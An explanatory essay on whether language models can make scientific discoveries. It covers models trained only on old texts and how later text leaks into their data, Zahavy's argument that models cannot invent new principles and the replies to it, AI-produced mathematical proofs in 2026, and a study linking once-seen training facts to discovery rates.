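For a project called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model, GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 and prompted it with the observations behind quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers came close to the later theories, but it did not rediscover either.

Near misses of this kind are easy to overrate. A statement that light consists of particles, for example, would sound like quantum theory to a modern reader, but Isaac Newton held that view two centuries before quantum theory. To count as a rediscovery, an answer would have to include something that only the new theory implies, such as the rule that each particle's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. The prompt also helps the model by singling out the few observations that turned out to matter. Picking these out from everything physicists were discussing in 1900 was a large part of the original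 achievement.

GPT-1900 was not completely isolated from modern ideas either. Its training to follow instructions used answers written freely by modern language models, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues note in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They also tested the model, which has 3.3 billion parameters, on the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren (unrelated to the ARC puzzles). It got 23.9%, while guessing gives about 25%. Nobody would expect a model at that level to rediscover relativity, even if language models in general could.

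### How later knowledge gets in

A cut-off date keeps out later text only if the documents are dated correctly. When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three laws from his first term. Roosevelt was elected in 1932, nearly two years after talkie's texts should have ended. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

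Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Later information can leak into the training data through modern documents with the wrong date and through old books with newer introductions or footnotes. Modern software for reading scanned pages can also add facts that aren't on the page, so the researchers avoid it even though it makes fewer mistakes than older software.

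Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later text into the training data of their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and a cut-off of 1913. The model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an early version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The probable sources were a series of reports on American minerals, which began in 1882, and the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. Library catalogues can date a whole series by its first volume, so twentieth-century volumes passed the date filter.

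To measure leakage more systematically, they asked several models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. The strict scoring rule required the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question, while the lenient rule required only the detail.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
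| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

(These are the versions trained to answer questions. For TypewriterLM, which has two, the table gives the one trained on more examples.)

The small numbers on the right are less reassuring than they look, because the models also fail to recall most of what they should know. Under the lenient rule, TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of the events before its cut-off and 0.6% of the later ones. If leaked events are as hard to recall as earlier ones, about 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 20.3), or roughly 35, were in its training data. The true share would be higher if leaked events appear in fewer documents than earlier ones, as they probably do, and lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses. The strict score for talkie is zero even though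 its makers know of several leaks.

Modern ideas can also enter a model when it is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge talkie's answers during this training, after which an earlier version of talkie answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, using only answers whose words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

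Leakage of later text into the training data matters mainly if a model succeeds. If a model produced general relativity, its training data might have included a misdated journal that described the theory, and the researchers would have to search billions of words to rule that out. But later text can only help the model, so leakage can't explain a failure.

### Old subjects and old wording

Luo and colleagues also used their models to test whether unfamiliar subjects or unfamiliar wording lowers performance more. They started with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday events. They removed the questions that required knowledge from after 1800, then had a modern model rewrite some of the rest in the style of the period, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

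| Model | Original questions | Timeless subjects only | Rewritten in old style |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern subjects from the questions made almost no difference. Changing the style helped the two smaller historical models and hurt both modern ones, so the rewrite didn't simply make the questions easier or harder for every model. The models were more sensitive to unfamiliar appearance than to unfamiliar meaning, as with the invented languages, where a new script did more harm than a new word order. This supports a version of the distance reading based on wording. A historical model's poor score on a modern test may therefore have little to do with its ability to reason.

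### Zahavy's argument

Hassabis's question assumes that a good enough language model might pass. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that current ones can't, because they lack one of three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

| Kind of inference | What we know | What we conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
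| Induction | These beans are from the bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction proposes an explanation, and Zahavy extends it to cases where the explanation is a new rule. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. On this view, they can't invent an explanation that has no precedent in language.

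Zahavy reaches this conclusion about general relativity by elimination:

1. Einstein can't have deduced his basic principles, because deduction starts from principles and works out their consequences.
2. He can't have found them by induction, because the data gave him almost no reason to look. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had hardly any error to reduce.
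3. He must therefore have found them by abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating lift. Language models have read descriptions of falling but have never felt it, so they can't do the same.

Zahavy grants that a model could probably derive the final equations if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions, so new proofs by frontier models don't contradict Zahavy's argument. Zahavy also limits the argument about physical simulation to the physical sciences. As a remedy, Zahavy suggests a simulated world in which a model can act and observe the results.

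The first step is sound, but the second is doubtful. Physicists had measured two kinds of mass, one that determines how strongly gravity pulls on a body and one that determines how strongly the body resists acceleration. By Einstein's time they knew that the two agreed to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory allows them to differ and gives no reason why they don't. This regularity in the data gives a learner that prefers short descriptions a reason to use one quantity in place of two. Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are the same thing explains why the two masses are equal. Zahavy replies that such simplicity is often visible only afterwards, and that Einstein had to work through a great deal of complexity to reach the final theory. That is a good reason to think the search would be hard, but it doesn't show that induction could play no part in it.

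The third step relies on Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but the lift argument is easy to put into words. In an accelerating lift far from any planet, the floor rises to meet whatever a passenger lets go of, so all objects seem to fall at the same rate. All objects also fall at the same rate under gravity, so the passenger can't tell the two situations apart by dropping things. Every part of this argument was available in text before 1907. But no one had thought of the comparison and taken it seriously as a principle of physics, and it isn't obvious that doing so required a body.

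Zahavy's own examples also became outdated quickly. In the January 2026 paper, Zahavy describes the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction, since the solver has to leap from a few examples to a hidden rule, but says they leave out the physical, hands-on part. The best models now do almost perfectly on those puzzles and on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where an agent has to act to discover the rules. A human designer thought of those rules and a player can discover them in an afternoon, so this is still a long way from discovering general relativity. But much of Zahavy's remaining case now depends on the claim about bodies.

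### The replies

Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, attack that claim with a different discovery. In 1900 Max Planck was trying to explain how much light a hot object gives off at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the total should be infinite. Planck instead assumed that matter exchanges energy with light only in separate packets:

E = hν

Here ν is the frequency of the light and h is a constant. At high frequencies each packet is so large that a warm object can rarely supply one, so the total stays finite. Planck reached this using mathematics he distrusted, and he later called it "an act of desperation". He didn't imagine any sensation to get there, so this one example shows that a major new principle doesn't always need a simulated physical experience.

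The Planck example is weaker evidence on the role of data. Balani and Panda claim that Planck had no dataset to compress, but they also mention that he already had a formula that fitted the measurements. He was looking for an assumption that would explain it. His situation was more favourable for a machine than Einstein's in 1907, because the target was known.

They also summarise a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by another route. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory, treated gravity as the effect of a certain kind of particle, and deduced most of the rest. So the equations don't depend on the lift thought experiment. But Feynman's starting points included a theory that didn't exist in 1915, and he knew what answer he was looking for. Somebody also had to invent the premises he used, so the reply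 doesn't remove the difficulty.

Michael Farmer raises a narrower objection in *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026). He describes "identity abduction", which is recognising that two separately developed ideas are really one, and argues that a good representation can reveal this without any physical interaction. Balani and Panda suggest that the equality of the two kinds of mass may be such a case. Farmer proposes a system to search for such identities, but says the design is not evidence that current models can find them.

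*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes the limit as still open to debate, because laboratories have confirmed some predictions made by AI systems such as Google's Co-Scientist. These confirmations show that models can produce useful new hypotheses. They would refute Zahavy only if one of those hypotheses introduced a principle that existing science could not express, and a prediction can succeed without doing that.

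Balani and Panda don't conclude that language models can give up a failed rule for a new one, as Planck did. They think this requires a consequence for being wrong, which models lack. Planck could not accept an infinite answer, but a language model uses the same amount of energy whether its answer is right or wrong, so nothing forces it to give up a bad rule. Their evidence is that models' uncertainty barely changes as tasks get harder. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 100% of familiar physics tasks right and 17% of the least familiar ones, but the spread of probabilities over its next words was almost the same for both.

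That is useful evidence that models don't reliably detect when a task is beyond their abilities, but weak evidence that they can't abandon a rule. When an agent's hypothesis fails a test, the failure appears in its prompt. The agents in ARC-AGI-3 and the Brainfuck experiments revised their rules this way, without using more energy per word. Balani and Panda acknowledge that they have not tested their theory's predictions.

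Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, defend a more modest scepticism. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI systems that have contributed to the first two, but put only a question mark under the third. They think the missing skill is posing the right question or inventing the right principle. Unlike Zahavy, they attribute the trend largely to human choices, since developers have rewarded accurate prediction more than simple theories. On this account, the gap could close if developers built systems with that skill.

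### What a small model's failure can show

The models available now are too weak to settle the argument. On the harder science questions, talkie scored 35.6%, compared with 28.2% for GPT-2 XL and 51.6% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size. On HellaSwag, talkie was level with GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019 and has about an eighth as many parameters. Modern models that perform at this level also fail nearly every test of unfamiliar rules, and nobody concludes from this that frontier models would fail too.

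Bad scans are part of the reason. In one scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City appears as the "Emerald Cit4", and many other words are unreadable. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Scanning presumably damages formulas more than prose, which is a particular problem in a physics test.

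Suppose one person thinks that a large enough language model could rediscover relativity but gives a model of talkie's size only a 1% chance, while another agrees with Zahavy and gives it no chance. The first expects failure with 99% probability and the second with 100%, so a failure favours Zahavy's view by a factor of only about 1.01, which is almost no evidence. A success would be very strong evidence against that view, if the researchers could rule out a leak.

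Larger models would make failure more informative, but none seems to have appeared since the summer. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. GPT-3 had about 13 times as many parameters as talkie. *Lüshi-1840*, from October, lists no historical model larger than talkie. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), from the same month, introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, but its corpus is only 3.1 billion words. Wilkowski (2026), in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?*, writes that there is still too little ready-to-use historical text to build really large models.

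More and cleaner old text may become available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT, and are developing better scanning software. The *BodleianLLM* project at Oxford's Bodleian Libraries began work in September 2026 on a model trained on carefully edited texts, which should contain far fewer errors. Even so, a model similar to the original ChatGPT would be far less capable than the models that now solve ARC puzzles.

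Until then, testing models on easier discoveries than relativity would be more informative. Levine and colleagues mention the helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and the 1942 patent for photocopying, all of which came after talkie's cut-off. Some of these probably needed only new combinations of known parts, while Turing's paper introduced a new concept. If larger historical models began to arrive at new combinations but made no progress on new concepts, that would be evidence for Zahavy's view, whether or not any of them could match Einstein.

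## Open problems in mathematics solved in 2026

The models trained on old texts are too small for us to conclude much from their failures. Frontier models are far stronger, and in 2026 they began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. A proof that nobody had written can't have been in the training data, so these results are the strongest evidence against a crude form of the claim, that models can only repeat what they have read.

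Unpublished work is a possible exception. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians overshadowed the announcement. Unpublished work is less of a worry for the Erdős problem below, because most experts believed the opposite of what the model proved.

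### Answers, methods and concepts

A new answer settles an open question, possibly with familiar methods. A new method gives mathematicians a new way to find answers. A new concept is an idea that earlier mathematics lacked, such as zero. The claim about similarity is mainly about concepts, so a new answer alone doesn't refute it.

The search for unusual elliptic curves has produced new results using an old method. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are fractions or whole numbers. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. A standard procedure turns it into others, such as x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and eventually into all of them. Because one starting solution is enough, this curve has rank 1. Curves of high rank need many starting solutions and are extremely rare.

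The record rank for an elliptic curve was 29 until August 2026. AI-assisted searches have since found thousands of curves of rank 30 or 31 and three of rank at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. All the new curves come from a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the record curves, sees no sign that anyone has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

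### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row have eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid has 12. A large square grid of n points has about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős did better by choosing a different distance in the same grid. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a typical point has 16 others at distance √65. If we shrink the grid so that this distance becomes one unit, there are about 8n pairs one unit apart. Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often, so the number of pairs outgrows any fixed multiple of n. But it grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

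In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n^0.014, is only about 25 when n is 10^100, but it eventually exceeds the extra factor from the square grid.

The model was a general-purpose reasoning system that OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. It produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then improved the presentation using OpenAI's coding tool. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Arul Shankar, reports that the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for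 a counterexample, although nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. It tried many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

### How the counterexample works

We can treat each point of Erdős's grid as a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used richer number systems, in which each number corresponds to one point in each of f different planes. In simplified form, the construction has three steps:

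1. Find many numbers that lie exactly one unit from zero in all f planes at once.
2. Collect the points of a regular lattice that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane. Many pairs of them differ by one of the numbers from step 1, so they are one unit apart in every plane.
3. Keep one plane and discard the others.

The improvement comes from letting f grow. Suppose a collection has at most 100^f points and at least 110^f pairs one unit apart. Since 110 is about 100^1.02, the number of pairs is at least the number of points to the power 1.02, however large f becomes. (The real margin is much smaller. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the power is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute the conjecture.)

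The construction fails if the lattice becomes too sparse as f grows. Infinite class field towers, which are infinite sequences of number systems, avoid this problem. Number theorists had known how to build them since the 1960s and had used them to design codes, but nobody had connected them with Erdős's question.

### How original was the proof?

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace the argument for step 1 to a paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and find that other researchers had already built stronger towers than the proof needs. The one new ingredient they identify is letting the number of planes grow.

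Experts had reasons to overlook this. Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation uses a single richer number system and gives the same result as Erdős's grid, whichever system one chooses. That calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many number systems, but limited the number of planes. Tsimerman had thought of letting that number grow, but was daunted because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

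Opinions differ on how original the model's work was. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* concludes that the model applied existing ideas cleverly but introduced no genuinely new technique. Shankar credits it with "original ingenious ideas". Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT, who worked on the orbit study, takes a middle position. He regards the result as real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, citing *Nature*. But he adds that the model, unlike Einstein, was combining ideas already in the literature.

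Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to make such judgments less subjective, based on the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the list takes k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possible lists. The number of possible lists grows from about a thousand at 10 bits to about a trillion at 40.

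Gowers thinks the list of hints for the Erdős problem would be short, consisting of looking for a counterexample, generalising the grid, trying number systems of increasing size, and perhaps a few more. A famous proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz on a related problem would probably need a much longer list. Gowers admits to "speculating wildly", but the idea explains why a result can look easy afterwards and still go unfound for 80 years. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a suitable group of experts could have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to assemble them.

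The model seems to have found a new answer and a modest new method, but no new concept. As in the subspace studies, it combined existing elements in a new way. These elements came from areas of mathematics that most specialists don't study together, so the combination was much harder to find than a new weighting of ten familiar inputs.

### Waves that focus

Gowers at first thought that OpenAI's model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample. Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by luck, but a proof seemed to need a major new idea. Five months later, OpenAI's models proved a central conjecture in every dimension.

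The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus. A circular ripple moving inwards becomes very tall for an instant as it reaches the centre. The conjecture is, roughly, that such extremes can't last, so the focusing averaged over time must be much milder than at its worst moment.

The local smoothing conjecture matters partly because it implies others, including the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this for three dimensions in 2025. Guth, Wang and Ruixiang Zhang had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers both conjectures in all dimensions.

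The technology outlet 爱范儿 reports that the model wrote the proof on 18 October and that the key step was a novel auxiliary partial differential equation. A version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, followed a day later. Adding an auxiliary equation is a familiar strategy in this area, but someone still has to find one that works, so it is fair to call this a new method. Whether it is also a new concept depends on what else mathematicians can do with it, and they have had the proof for only six weeks.

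The result weakens the suggestion that AI succeeds mainly by stumbling on counterexamples. Gowers had predicted in May that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had seemed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a million, the estimate is about 130 too high, since it gives roughly 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that puts a tight limit on such errors. For all but small values of x, it implies that the error is less than:

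√x × ln(x) / (8π)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When x is a million, the limit is about 550. When x is a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, or roughly one ten-thousandth of a per cent of x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge began with a simpler setting, then steered the work towards one where two ideas looked likely to combine. Alpöge said Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Two organisations that support Lean endorsed the proof on 21 November.

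The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to over 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones, but it can't identify the steps that contain the important ideas. The hypothesis is therefore true, but outsiders can't yet judge how original the proof is or how to divide the credit for its ideas between Alpöge and Claude.

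Experts have made more progress with an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians have worked through the proof, and that one called its implications "staggering".

| Result | New answer | New method | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves of rank 30 and above | Yes | No, the main technique dates from 2006 | No |
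| Erdős's unit distances | Yes | A modest one, built mostly from known tools | None that the nine mathematicians identify |
| Local smoothing | Yes | Probably, the auxiliary equation | Too early to judge |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

There is conclusive evidence that models have produced new answers, and good evidence that they have produced new methods. Nobody has yet shown that a model introduced a new concept in one of these proofs, so they don't refute Zahavy's argument that models can't do so. However, the proof most likely to contain a new concept is also the hardest to read.

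### Why mathematics suits these models

A model can draw on far more of the mathematical literature than any person can. Castelvecchi wrote in *Nature* in May 2026 (*AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*) that AI systems were still mostly reusing techniques from existing papers. Many open problems may need only a technique from a distant field, so reuse could be enough to solve them.

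Proofs are also easier to check than most kinds of work, and a wrong proof does little harm if a program or an expert can detect it. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems, some of which they solve. Wood warns that the published successes leave out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The successes therefore show that a model can solve a new problem, but not how often it will.

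Checking also helps during training. Developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers to mathematical problems, so models get a lot of practice at solving them. An open conjecture is a new question, but proving things is a very familiar task, and every term in Erdős's question was in the training data. In that respect, these problems are less foreign to a model than an invented rule for the plus sign.

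Success may not carry over to work without these advantages. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kucharski similarly argues in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence* that axioms can fail when applied to the real world. Kenneth Chang of The New York Times contrasts mathematics with physics in an article translated into Russian as *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (2026). A physicist's theory must be true of the world as well as consistent, and checking that can take years of experiments.

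The gap doesn't prove that models can't do open-ended work, since developers have trained them harder on tasks that can be marked automatically, and progress on other tasks is harder to measure. Gowers guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. New mathematical concepts usually come from these activities, and Lean can't check whether a definition is fruitful.

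### Discoveries and facts seen once

A November 2026 study, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues), tries to use a model's training data to predict how many discoveries the model can make. It focuses on monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in training. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, assuming each document contains one fact.

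The reasoning comes from an old rule for estimating what a sample has missed. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and 30 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had used this rule to show that some calibrated models, which give each kind of statement a probability close to how often it actually occurs, must produce falsehoods.

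Uzunoglu and colleagues add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Let β be the highest probability of being true that any of these statements has. Leaving aside a term for the limited size of the sample, they prove that:

expected share of discoveries ≤ β × (monofact rate + calibration error)

With a monofact rate of 30%, a calibration error of 2% and a β of 0.5, discoveries can make up at most 16% of the model's output on average. There is also a proven lower limit, but it is useful only if the model's new statements mostly stay on the frontier. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model will produce about one false frontier statement for each discovery.

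They tested the theory by fine-tuning two open models, with 12 and about 20 billion parameters, on data with different monofact rates:

- **Materials science:** the model had to give the exact formula of a material with certain properties. The test materials first appeared in a database after the models' training data ended. A monofact was a combination of chemical elements that occurred in only one training example.
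- **Genomics:** the model had to find the single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of cell. A monofact was a sequence with no close relative in the training set.

In both fields, the models made more discoveries as the monofact rate rose. More reasoning raised the scores but didn't change the pattern. In a separate test on materials, falsehoods increased too. The pattern disappeared when the model trained on the second dataset three or five times, which made it less well calibrated. Training on DNA alone did little for materials, so the models had not learned a general ability to make discoveries.

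Varied data helped the small transformers, and monofacts could simply be a sign of that variety. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues used 10,000 examples and 5,000 combinations of elements throughout, and changed only how evenly the examples were spread across the combinations. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. But at the highest rate, 40%, the combinations that weren't monofacts had six examples each, compared with two at a rate of zero. The model could therefore learn more about how formulas vary within a combination, which might explain part of the gain.

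A "discovery" in these experiments is a correct entry in a known format, such as a chemical formula, so the study doesn't test whether models can find new methods or concepts. It also doesn't explain the mathematical results, because a model can in principle reach a theorem by reasoning from axioms, regardless of how often related facts appeared in its training data.

The link between discoveries and falsehoods helps explain the advantage of mathematics. If half of a model's plausible new statements are false, a mathematician with a proof checker can easily discard every proof that fails, while a chemist may have to make each material to test the model's claim about it.
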